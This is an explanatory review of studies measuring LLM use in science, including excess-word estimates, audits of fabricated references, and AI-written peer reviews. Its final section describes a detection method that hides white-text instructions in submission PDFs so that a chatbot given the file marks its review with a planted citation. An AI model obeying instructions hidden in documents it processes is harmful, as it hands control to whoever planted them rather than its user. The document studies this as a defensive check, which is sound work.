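The highest estimate comes from two members of Kobak's group and a new colleague. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) improve the excess-word method by allowing for texts that would have contained the word anyway. In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts they studied contained the word "these", compared with a projected 33%. The excess is 17 points. But a chatbot could add the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so the minimum is 17/67, or 25%. In general:

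AI share ≥ (observed frequency − expected frequency) / (1 − expected frequency)

The two sides would be equal if every AI-edited text contained the word. No single word is that common, so Holzwarth and colleagues used large sets of words and counted texts that contained at least one. They chose sets so that nearly every text would contain at least one of the words, and treated the result as an estimate rather than a minimum. The estimate for abstracts from 2024 was 31%, more than twice the earlier 13.5%. For full papers in PubMed Central, an open collection of biomedical articles, it was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. 王 (2026) reports in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* that Kobak at first suspected the team had made a mistake.

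A paper counts towards the 89% if a chatbot edited any part of it. When Holzwarth and colleagues looked at random 255-word passages, the December figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The result agrees fairly well with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents said they used AI to help with writing.

However, the improved formula is more sensitive to errors in the projection. Holzwarth and colleagues used one set of words to compare countries. In 2022, 83% of papers contained at least one of these words, and in 2025, 95% did. If the human frequency had stayed at 83%, the AI share would be 12/17, or 71%. (Their own figure is 68%, because they project a slight rise in the human frequency.) If people had started using the words more on their own, raising the human frequency to 88%, the share would be 7/12, or 58%. A five-point error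 in the projection therefore changes the estimate by 13 points. Their simulation doesn't measure the effect of such errors, because it treats the human frequencies as known.

A 2026 paper estimates that authors wrote more than half of recent astronomy papers with help from a language model. It notes that the frequency words would have had without such models "stopped being observable in November 2022" (quoted in telescoper, 2026, *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, a journal editor's blog). Every estimate therefore depends on how researchers choose to model that frequency.

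| Study | Texts | Period | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Articles in all fields | 2023 | At least 1.15–1.63% |
| Desaire and colleagues | Introductions in ten MDPI journals | 2023 to early 2024 | 1–3% |
| Liang and colleagues | Sentences in computer science abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% |
| Gray | Articles in all fields | 2024 | At least 12% |
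| Siler | Articles from four publishers | 2025 | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 2025 | 77% |

Much of the spread arises because the studies measured different things at different times. The broad definition used by Holzwarth and colleagues seems the most suitable for comparison with leftover chatbot phrases, since authors who only want their English corrected can also paste in "Regenerate response". But it would be wrong to divide a count from 2023 by a share from 2025, because AI use was several times as common in 2025 as in 2023.

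### Did journals' policies make a difference?

Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University, who found that only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed AI use, mainly studied whether journals' rules on AI affected how much authors used it. They collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals and applied the mixture method to the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published from January 2021 to June 2025.

About 70% of the journals had a policy. The AI share rose at a similar rate in journals with and without one, and the small difference was well within what chance would produce. He and Bu conclude that the policies have largely failed to restrain AI use, but few were meant to restrain it. Only 27 journals banned AI-written text, while 3,556 permitted it as long as authors disclosed it. The study also lacks the policies' adoption dates, so some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers.

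Disclosure is a fairer test of the policies, and they look weak on it. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, which is roughly what we would expect if policies had no effect. He and Bu estimate that in the first quarter of 2025, 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. That ratio probably overstates concealment, because they looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, while a few journals collect them in cover letters or submission forms. Gray also notes that, under the most widely accepted position, copyediting needs no disclosure.

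Other groups of authors seem more open. Liang and colleagues found that two of 200 computer science preprints from February 2024 disclosed using a language model. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using one, though some may have used it for tasks other than writing.

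### The limits of vocabulary as evidence

Marker words don't stay useful for long. In March and April 2024, several studies publicised the words that chatbots overuse. Gray describes research showing that authors stopped using some of the best-known ones almost at once, while the frequency of less famous markers kept rising. A researcher who relied on "delve" alone might have concluded that scientists were giving up AI. Gray therefore chose words that had not been publicised for his 2025 study. New models may also overuse different words, which would gradually make a mixture model fitted to an old chatbot's prose less accurate.

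People may also be picking up the chatbots' words, and there is some evidence of this in speech. Neither method can show whether a scientist picked up the word "crucial" from chatbots or a chatbot inserted it. Kobak and colleagues expect the effect to be small and slow. Holzwarth and colleagues agree, but add that other people consciously avoid such words and that it is unclear which tendency is stronger. The uncertainty has grown each year since 2022.

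Programs that judge individual texts have wrongly flagged language learners' writing as AI output, and some peer reviewers now treat "delve" as a sign that the author isn't a native speaker. Estimates for whole collections are less vulnerable to this error. Liang and colleagues obtained low figures for 2022, although the literature they studied had many multilingual authors. In the data of Holzwarth and colleagues, 79% of the 2022 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers contained at least one marker word, compared with 92% of papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the figures were 95% and 96%. The old habits of second-language writers therefore can't explain the high estimates for their countries. Still, a high estimate for South Korea doesn't justify suspicion of any particular Korean author.

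Even a perfect estimate of the AI share would not measure how much of the text anyone had checked, because a checked paragraph and an unread one can have the same vocabulary. Gray points out in 王's article that polished and wholly generated texts also look alike, which makes it hard for journals to screen out the worst submissions.

Some evidence connects AI vocabulary with poor work. Gray cites a study that found more marker words in papers that journals later retracted, and Holzwarth and colleagues take the rise in fabricated references as a sign that scientists sometimes fail to review AI output critically. These correlations across many papers don't show how many of the other papers were carefully reviewed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that complex language, a traditional signal of a paper's quality, is becoming unreliable as scientists adopt AI.

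Records of chatbot use come closer to showing whether people check the output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on an OpenAI plan for academic researchers. On average, the scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. This share does not measure how often they checked the answers. A scientist who reads an answer closely and corrects it in a word processor sends no further message, and one who asks ChatGPT to check its own work may never read the result.

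## Citations of papers that do not exist

Fabricated references are much better evidence of whether authors checked their text than marker words are. A cited work either exists or it doesn't, and anyone can try to look it up. Authors who look up every source they cite should publish almost no fabricated references, however heavily they use AI. Proofreading for style won't remove them, because an invented article with a plausible title and real researchers listed as authors looks like a real one.

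Unlike leftover chatbot phrases, fabricated references also have a usable denominator, the total number of references in a collection of papers. Researchers can calculate what fraction of those references cite papers that do not exist.

How often a chatbot invents references depends on the model and on the request. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models, all but one released in 2025, for lists of papers in 40 areas of computer science. The share of references that did not exist ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for one from Tencent, and GPT-5 invented 51%. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models, mostly from 2025, and found rates between 11% and 57%. Every model did worse when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for classics, and none gave formal references unless the prompt requested them.

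Newer models have since replaced most of these. Xu and colleagues also required a fixed number of references each time, which probably encourages a model to invent some. For *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) had two newer AI agents each write an entire survey paper in early 2026. They counted a reference as hallucinated if the work was invented or if a real work was listed with invented authors. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated three of its 53 references, and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 hallucinated six of its 50. They then told both agents to check and fix their references. Claude left one uncorrected, and Codex still had six because it fixed one and introduced another.

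These leak rates apply to references that a chatbot supplies. An author who uses a chatbot only to correct the English should get few or no references from it, so the rate across all AI-assisted drafts must be much lower.

### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for fabricated references across most of science. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, bioRxiv, PubMed Central and the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), which holds working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. PubMed Central consists largely of peer-reviewed journal articles, and Zhao and colleagues used a random tenth of its recent ones. The other three collections contain preprints, which authors usually post before peer review.

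The researchers checked only titles. Their software extracted the title of each reference and searched for a similar one in two large databases of scholarly work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest did not cite academic works, so the researchers used a language model to remove those, which left 2.33% unmatched. They then extracted the remaining titles again, more accurately, and a new search reduced the figure to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar and accepted one if there was a clear match or if Google Scholar showed several papers citing a work with the same title.

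A reference may have failed every step because it was badly formatted or because the work was too obscure for the databases, not because it was fabricated. Authors published such references long before ChatGPT, and the share of references without a match was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier rate as the normal level of error and counted only the excess, much as Kobak and colleagues did with words. Suppose that five references in every thousand had no match in 2021 and nine had none in 2025. The method would attribute the extra four to AI, without identifying which four.

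| Collection | Papers | References | Fabricated share, August 2025 | Fabricated references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would contain 146,932 fabricated references from 2025. This figure is less precise than it looks, because nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the count is evidently about ten times the number found in the sample. SSRN has by far the highest rate but adds little to the total, because it had only about 40,000 references that month, 767 of them fabricated.

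The estimate also assumes that the normal error rate has stayed the same. It may have risen a little, because papers from 2025 cite newer works than papers from 2021 do, and databases have had less time to index them. But that would not easily explain why the steepest rise began in mid-2024, or why arXiv papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI writing had more unmatched references. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use and fabricated references was 0.44.

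Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound. Their test misses real titles with invented authors and invented titles that several papers have already cited.

Most papers with fabricated references contain only a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. The education study in *PLOS ONE*, with 18 unverifiable references out of 76, is therefore an unusually bad case. If many authors had pasted whole reference lists from the chatbots of 2025 without looking at them, there should be more papers like it. In most affected papers, the authors probably checked some of a chatbot's suggestions or took only a few references from it.

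Inexperienced authors were more likely to cite works that don't exist. On arXiv, the last authors on papers with such citations, who in many fields are the most senior, had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than the last authors on comparable papers. Authors working alone or in small teams also cited nonexistent works at higher rates. A large team has more people who might notice an unfamiliar source, though it may differ from a small team in other ways.

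### What moderators and journals remove

Zhao and colleagues also estimated what share of fabricated references get past arXiv's moderators, who use software to help screen submissions and reject some before they appear on the site. The researchers had access to 30,981 rejected submissions. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation.

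That rate does not measure how often moderators notice fabricated references, because arXiv does not ask them to audit reference lists and they accept or reject each manuscript as a whole. A moderator who rejects a poor paper also removes its fabricated references, perhaps without having seen them, and the author may then post the paper elsewhere. The two figures together imply that rejected manuscripts contained only about 6% of all submitted references, so moderation removed fabricated references at nearly four times the rate of references in general. Moderators seem to be fairly good at spotting the kind of paper that contains fabricated references.

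Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions in PubMed Central, where 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. This figure comes closer to measuring how often fabricated references survive peer review and editing, because editors, reviewers, copyeditors and authors all had a chance to correct the list. Some of the other 14.7% were presumably removed by accident when an author cut a paragraph.

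This comparison includes only papers that a journal eventually published. It leaves out papers that an editor rejected after finding a fabricated reference and that no other journal took, so the 85.3% overstates how often fabricated references survive among all submissions. An unmatched reference can also be a real but obscure work, which a careful editor would rightly leave alone, and any of these among the traced references would raise the figure. The comparison also leaves out fabricated references that authors added during revision.

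Rejections may keep many fake citations out of published papers. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. They also quote Joe Shockman, whose company, Grounded AI, sells reference-checking software. He said that the software flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in publications, which suggests that publishers catch a large proportion. The difference might also arise because publishers reject weak papers for other reasons, or because the publishers testing the software had unusually bad submissions.

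Shockman's tenfold difference and the 85.3% can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because journals may remove fabricated references mainly by rejecting the papers that contain them and rarely by correcting the reference lists of papers they publish. Few journals seem to have checked these lists systematically. In 2026 PLOS was still "exploring options" for screening references across all its journals, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

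### The *Lancet* audit

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues tried to identify individual fabricated references rather than estimate an excess. They scanned 2.5 million open-access papers that appeared in PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. They kept only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each record. According to HealthDay (2026), this left 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references.

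The team's software looked up each identifier and compared the record with the reference in the paper. If they didn't match, the software applied several filters and then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the cited work. If any of them had the work, only the reference's identifier was wrong. If none did, the team classified the reference as fabricated.

*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (CIDRAP, 2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in early 2026, up to mid-February. When flagged references were reviewed manually, about 91% proved to be fabricated, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 are false positives. Practical Neurology adds that the team did not measure recall, the share of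 all fabricated references that the software found.

Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but a 2025 article on a type of urinary surgery had far more. Of the 30 references the team checked in it, 60% were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the article's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. The team could not establish who or what had invented the references, but some patterns suggested paper mills. For example, 11 papers in one surgical journal had the same two core authors, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total.

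### Why the two audits disagree

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained twice as many fabricated references in August 2025 alone as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. In their *Lancet* audit, Topaz and colleagues found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers by the end of 2025. With an average of 39 verified references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, one-twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate. The two groups used collections of similar size, so the difference must come from their methods.

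The main reason is probably that the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. PubMed gives identifiers only to records it holds, and publishers usually add them by matching each reference to its record. A reference to a work that doesn't exist should normally have no identifier, so the audit would have left it out. The audit could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's identifier, because a chatbot had made up the number or the matching had gone wrong. We should therefore expect most fabricated references to be among the 23% that Topaz and colleagues excluded. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, write that references with a DOI also qualified, but HealthDay and Practical Neurology mention only PubMed identifiers.

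Topaz and colleagues also used filters to avoid false positives, so they may have missed an unknown number of fabricated references. Zhao's group may have overcounted, because its excess could include real works that the databases lack.

Naddaf and Quill's feature in *Nature* contains a third measurement that supports the higher estimate. Grounded AI ran its software on more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had genuine references, and 13 were unclear. At least 1.6% of the publications were therefore affected, but the journalists did not check several hundred others that the software had also flagged as risky. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that the share of papers with an unmatched reference rose by at least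 two percentage points in each collection.

If the 1.6% rate held for all roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. Some of these references would be ordinary human errors, but it is unclear how many because the *Nature* analysis had no earlier years for comparison.

One in 277 is therefore much too low an estimate of the share of biomedical papers that contain a fabricated reference. The *Lancet* audit is better evidence of the trend, because it applied the same method to every year. It cautions that changes in indexing and more activity by paper mills may have contributed to the rise.

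### Audits of conference papers

In computer science, researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, where several experts review each paper. Xu and colleagues used their own software to check 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. The software flagged 2,530 references, which 16 research assistants spent about a month checking by hand. More than half were real, and 490 cited websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid, including 603 that nobody could trace and 136 with errors such as the wrong title.

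These invalid references were in 1.07% of the papers. The yearly figure stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. Since the earlier average was 0.89%, we would expect more than half of the 2025 figure even if nothing had changed, so looking only at 2025 could overstate AI's effect.

The assistants also checked 400 references that the software had passed and found no invalid ones, but this result is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would be more than 16,000 of the 2.2 million references.

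Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a sharper rise at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing. They confirmed fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last of the three held in 2025, the figure was 3.7%. They mainly checked references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, so they will have missed some fabricated ones.

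Peer review seems to have filtered out a few of the affected papers. Of the manuscripts submitted to EMNLP 2025 and made public, 24.3% contained a reference that the software could not match, compared with 18.8% of the papers the conference published. But most submissions never became public, and most of the unmatched references were false alarms. Across all the published papers in the study, only one in ten of those flagged had a confirmed fabrication. Reviewers also missed some affected papers. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers' final checks before ACL 2026 found citations of non-existent works in more than 100 already accepted papers.

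GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, examined 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most prestigious in AI. It found at least 100 fabricated references in 51 papers, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Ansari (2026) counts 53 such papers in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* and notes that three to five experts had reviewed each one.

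Stringhini and Blackburn then ran their own program on 50 of these papers and confirmed 107 hallucinated references, 71 of which were on GPTZero's list. Authors had already corrected another 26 on that list. GPTZero had therefore missed about a third of the 107, although the two groups may have defined hallucinated references differently.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a much higher figure for NeurIPS, with at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one paper in 20 from 2025. It reports a similar figure for USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. Its definition of a hallucinated reference includes citations of real papers with badly wrong author lists, which Xu and colleagues did not look for.

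The estimate also relies on a program called RefChecker. When Badalova and Mayr tested five such programs on 104 references, RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. The NeurIPS audit ignored small discrepancies and searched the web again for doubtful references, so its false-positive rate should be far lower. But hallucinated references usually make up less than 1% of the total, so even a few false positives per thousand references would distort the result.

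İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, is a warning of how large this error can be. İlter's software could not find 17% of the 5,514 references in 50 survey papers about AI, and İlter concluded that nearly one citation in five leads nowhere. By the paper's own classification, however, 78.5% of the missing references were real works whose text the software had garbled while reading the PDF. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, resembled no known work. İlter later changed the title to *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

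| Audit | Papers | Share with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedicine, 2025 | 0.2% |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1.6%, including serious errors |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | At least 2.6% |
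| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | About 5%, with two or more |

The rise also appears in smaller fields. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, confirmed three hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

Some conferences now check submissions for fabricated references and reject those that have them, which gives an idea of the rate before peer review. Stringhini and Blackburn ran such checks for two conferences and found multiple fabricated references in 8 of 408 submissions to a security conference, and at least one in 11 of 298 submissions to a conference on social media. USENIX Security rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions for this reason. These rates of 2% to 4% are not much higher than those in published papers at other conferences. We would expect roughly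 this if reviewers seldom look up references, but the conferences differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

Fortune (2026) reported that the AI conference ICLR had hired GPTZero to screen its submissions. GPTZero had already examined more than 700,000 references in submissions for 2026 and flagged 9,000 for manual checks. About 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged reference, but the organisers declined to tell *Nature* how many they had rejected.

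### What authors and reviewers say they check

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and received 94 valid responses. Of these respondents, 41.5% said they copied citation entries into their papers without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 17% cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Only 30 respondents answered as reviewers; 23 of them (76.7%) did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

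With 30 reviewers, the true share who don't check thoroughly could be from about 60% to 90%. Xu and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and emails to authors and reviewers, so people who care about citations may have been more likely to reply. People also tend to exaggerate their diligence. In the same survey, 86.7% reported verifying citations, which is hard to reconcile with 41.5% copying entries unchecked.

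Reviewers may skip the reference list without neglecting their duty. In the survey, 91.5% of respondents held authors primarily responsible for accurate citations, and 3.2% chose reviewers. A fabricated reference in a published paper is therefore good evidence that the authors did not check it, but weak evidence of how carefully the reviewers read the rest of the paper.

Authors may also believe that they have checked more than they have. In early 2026 Guillaume Cabanac received an alert that the *International Dental Journal* had published a paper citing his work. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal, and the DOI did not lead to his preprint. A coauthor of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to find possible references and had "independently reviewed and verified" them all. He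 said the faulty one was a corrupted suggestion from a language model, which someone had inadvertently added during drafting. If so, the team checked the references it knew about but not the final list.

### Wrong references with innocent causes

A reference to a non-existent work can arise without a chatbot, and its author may have read the real source. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cited the same 2020 article, on a technique called AugMix, under a title it never had. They traced the error to OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, whose ready-made citation for the article had the wrong title. Some authors may instead have copied the error from one another. Either way, the citing authors could have read the article carefully and still published the wrong title because they didn't compare the citation with the article's first page.

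Such errors can spread easily, because 73% of the survey's respondents said they relied on the "Cite" button in Google Scholar. Sakai and colleagues found an entry there for a paper on attacks against language models, supposedly from the ACL 2024 conference. The conference published no such paper, but other papers have cited it. Sakai and colleagues argue that authors who rely on these entries have still failed to consult the original. That must be true when no original exists, but in the AugMix case authors could have relied on the entry and still consulted the original.

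Other untraceable references predate chatbots. A 2022 USENIX Security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but Xu and colleagues searched that conference's complete proceedings and did not find it. They suggest that some untraceable references are to internal or restricted documents.

AI can also corrupt a reference to something the author has read. Naddaf and Quill write that an author in a hurry might ask a language model to format a reference list without realising that it has reworded titles or changed DOIs. Chris Graf, the research-integrity director at Springer Nature, told them that some authors had documented where such an error arose, for example in a translation tool, and had shown that the rest of the paper was reliable, but said that fabricated references more often reflect broader problems with the content.

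Fabricated references are also becoming harder to detect by searching for them. Google Scholar can list a work because other papers cite it, even if no copy is available. Zhao and colleagues found that references to works known only from such listings have increased steeply since 2024. Stringhini and Blackburn found hallucinated references that Google Scholar listed because AI-generated papers on arXiv had cited them. An author who searches for one of these titles will find an entry and may reasonably conclude that the work exists.

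## AI-written peer reviews

A reviewer who pastes the paper into a chatbot and submits the answer unread has checked nothing, whereas one who doesn't look up references may still have read the paper closely and found its real faults. Reviewers are the human check on the authors' work, so an unread AI review means that this check is missing, even though the journal has recorded it as done.

In August 2023, Rakesh Verma of the University of Houston, Nachum Dershowitz of Tel Aviv University and three colleagues submitted an article on detecting deception to a respected computational linguistics journal. In November, the editor-in-chief sent them three reviews, one of which seemed to them mostly written by a chatbot. *The Pitfalls of Publishing in the Age of LLMs* (Verma and Dershowitz, 2024) reproduces that review in full without naming the journal.

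"Reviewer B" found some new information in the article but added that "it's essential to assess whether these contributions significantly advance" the field. The journal had presumably asked the reviewer to assess that. The review also recommends changing "in recent years" to "in the recent years", which would introduce a mistake. A list of rewritten sentences is followed by a note on what the revisions "aim to" achieve, which is arguably left over from a chatbot's explanation to its user.

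The authors complained on 1 December and sent a reminder in January. An editor replied that the reviewer's conduct was unacceptable and the journal would not use the reviewer again. The editor had chosen this person because the manuscript cited their work. The authors were not satisfied, because the editor had forwarded the review without noticing anything wrong and nothing would stop the reviewer from doing the same at another journal. The editor-in-chief answered that an executive committee was urgently setting up an ethics committee to write a policy on such misconduct. The authors replied that this was little comfort, because their manuscript had already lost its confidentiality when the reviewer gave it to a chatbot. They received no further response.

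The journal rejected the article, and its authors considered only one of the three reviews usable. Rejected authors are not neutral judges of their reviewers, but anyone can read Reviewer B's report, and few, if any, of its sentences seem to have required expertise.

### Conference reviews in 2023

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first large estimate of how common AI-written peer reviews are. The group studied reviews from four AI conferences whose reviewers already had access to ChatGPT, using the mixture method they later applied to papers.

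| Conference | Reviews | AI share of sentences, last edition before ChatGPT | AI share of sentences, first edition after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2023 (language processing) | 6,419 | No data | 16.9% |
| ICLR 2024 (machine learning) | 27,992 | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS 2023 (machine learning) | 14,389 | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL 2023 (robotics) | 759 | 2.4% | 6.5% |

Reviews for 15 Nature portfolio journals showed no significant rise. Liang and colleagues suggest that other sciences responded differently to the new tools, and that language processing specialists knew them best. Workload may also have contributed to the difference, since conference reviewers typically have several papers to review by the same date.

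The AI share was slightly higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. It was also higher among reviewers who rated their own confidence at 2 or less out of 5, and among those who took less part in the later discussion with the authors. It was lower in reviews that cited other research, which the study identified by the expression "et al." These patterns suggest that reviewers who used AI may have been short of time or interest. But Liang and colleagues point out that people who use ChatGPT might have cited little and replied seldom without it, so the correlations are better evidence of who used AI than of how it affected their reviews.

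These estimates also can't show whether the reviewers had read the papers. Liang and colleagues reduced human reviews to outlines and had a language model expand the outlines into full reviews, and their method counted the result as AI text. A reviewer who read a paper, made notes and let ChatGPT write them up would therefore raise the estimate. The researchers wrote that they did not believe many reviewers were having ChatGPT write entire reviews.

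That was a reasonable view of 2023, but the figures are now out of date. A 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers found that 53% of reviewers used AI in some way during peer review, according to Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*.

### A fifth of the reviews at ICLR 2026

In November 2025, many authors who had submitted papers to ICLR complained of receiving AI-written reviews. One reported a review with 40 AI-generated questions. The AI researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty to anyone who would analyse the whole conference, which was possible because ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, took up the offer.

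Pangram's program sorts each text into one of five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated, with three degrees of AI editing in between. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the program labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

As a control, Pangram ran the program on ICLR reviews from 2022. The program wrongly labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI and one in 10,000 as heavily edited, but none as fully AI-generated. Even if it had labelled one human review in 10,000 as fully AI-generated, such errors would account for only about eight of the 15,899.

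Pangram has a commercial interest in showing that AI reviews are common and that its software can find them, but academic researchers have since tested the software on their own sets of reviews. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models polish or rework them and also write new reviews of the same papers. Pangram's software caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the untouched human ones. These results may slightly overstate the software's accuracy, because the old reviews are public and Pangram may have trained its software on them.

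Pangram was less accurate on human reviews that a model had only polished, labelling 3.1% of them as AI-generated. Saha and colleagues therefore warn that the 21% probably includes reviews that people partly wrote. But polishing alone can't have inflated the figure much. If 30,000 of the ICLR reviews had been human drafts polished by AI, Pangram would have mislabelled only 930 of them at an error rate of 3.1%.

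Reviews with content from both a person and a model are a bigger problem. In one of the tests, a model received the paper and a human reviewer's main points, and expanded the points from about 160 words to nearly 680. Saha and colleagues caution that detectors can label such mixed reviews as fully AI-generated. Nobody knows how many of the 15,899 reviews began as a reviewer's own notes.

Emi argues from the scores that many reviewers delegated the judgement to AI. If they had used AI only to express their own opinions, AI-written reviews should have had the same average score as human ones, but their average was higher. Language models do tend to give high scores. When Fichtl and colleagues had three models review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, GPT-5 gave an average score of 6.8 and the two others 7.9, while the human reviewers gave 4.3. Still, reviewers who rely on AI may be more lenient to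 begin with. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know the subject well might hesitate to reject a paper and also turn to a chatbot. The higher scores suggest that at least some reviewers delegated the judgement, but they don't show how many.

The day after Emi published the estimate, ICLR (2025) announced that it would use detection software to select suspicious reviews and rely on its area chairs to judge them. Area chairs are researchers who oversee the reviewers of a group of papers. ICLR would penalize reviewers who had posted false claims or invented references, and might reject those reviewers' own papers.

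ICLR (2026) later reported that it had run two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. It asked the chairs to consider the flag as one aspect of a review's quality, because it did not want to punish reviewers who had used AI to write up sound judgements. Reviewers who repeatedly submitted low-quality reviews would lose their place in the reviewer pool. The account does not give the number of flagged reviews or removed reviewers, so it cannot be used to check Pangram's count.

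ICLR's approach is sensible, but it depends on area chairs having time to compare a review with the paper, and they had little that year. After someone leaked the identities of many authors and reviewers, ICLR assigned new area chairs to every paper and asked them to infer how the interrupted discussions would have ended.

### Marked submissions

Detection software judges style, so a person who naturally writes like a chatbot may repeatedly come under suspicion. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed a test that does not depend on style. The conference hides an instruction in the PDF of each submission, for example in white text on a white background. Human readers don't see it, but a chatbot that receives the file does. The instruction might tell the chatbot to begin its review with "Following" and a made-up citation consisting of a surname,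 "et al." and a year. The organisers then check whether the review contains that citation.

The statistical guarantee comes from choosing the mark at random. Rao and colleagues combined 9,999 surnames with 11 years to get 109,989 possible citations, and drew one for each paper. If a human reviewer happens to open a review with one of these citations, the chance that it is the one hidden in that paper is 1 in 109,989. The chance is the same however the reviewer writes, because the draw was independent of the review.

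A conference has to test thousands of reviews, however, and small risks add up. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk equally among the tests. If the organisers of a conference with 10,000 reviews wanted at most a 1% risk of accusing anyone wrongly, each review could carry a risk of only one in a million. The smallest possible risk for a review that contains one of the citations is 1 in 109,989, so the corrected test would never flag any review.

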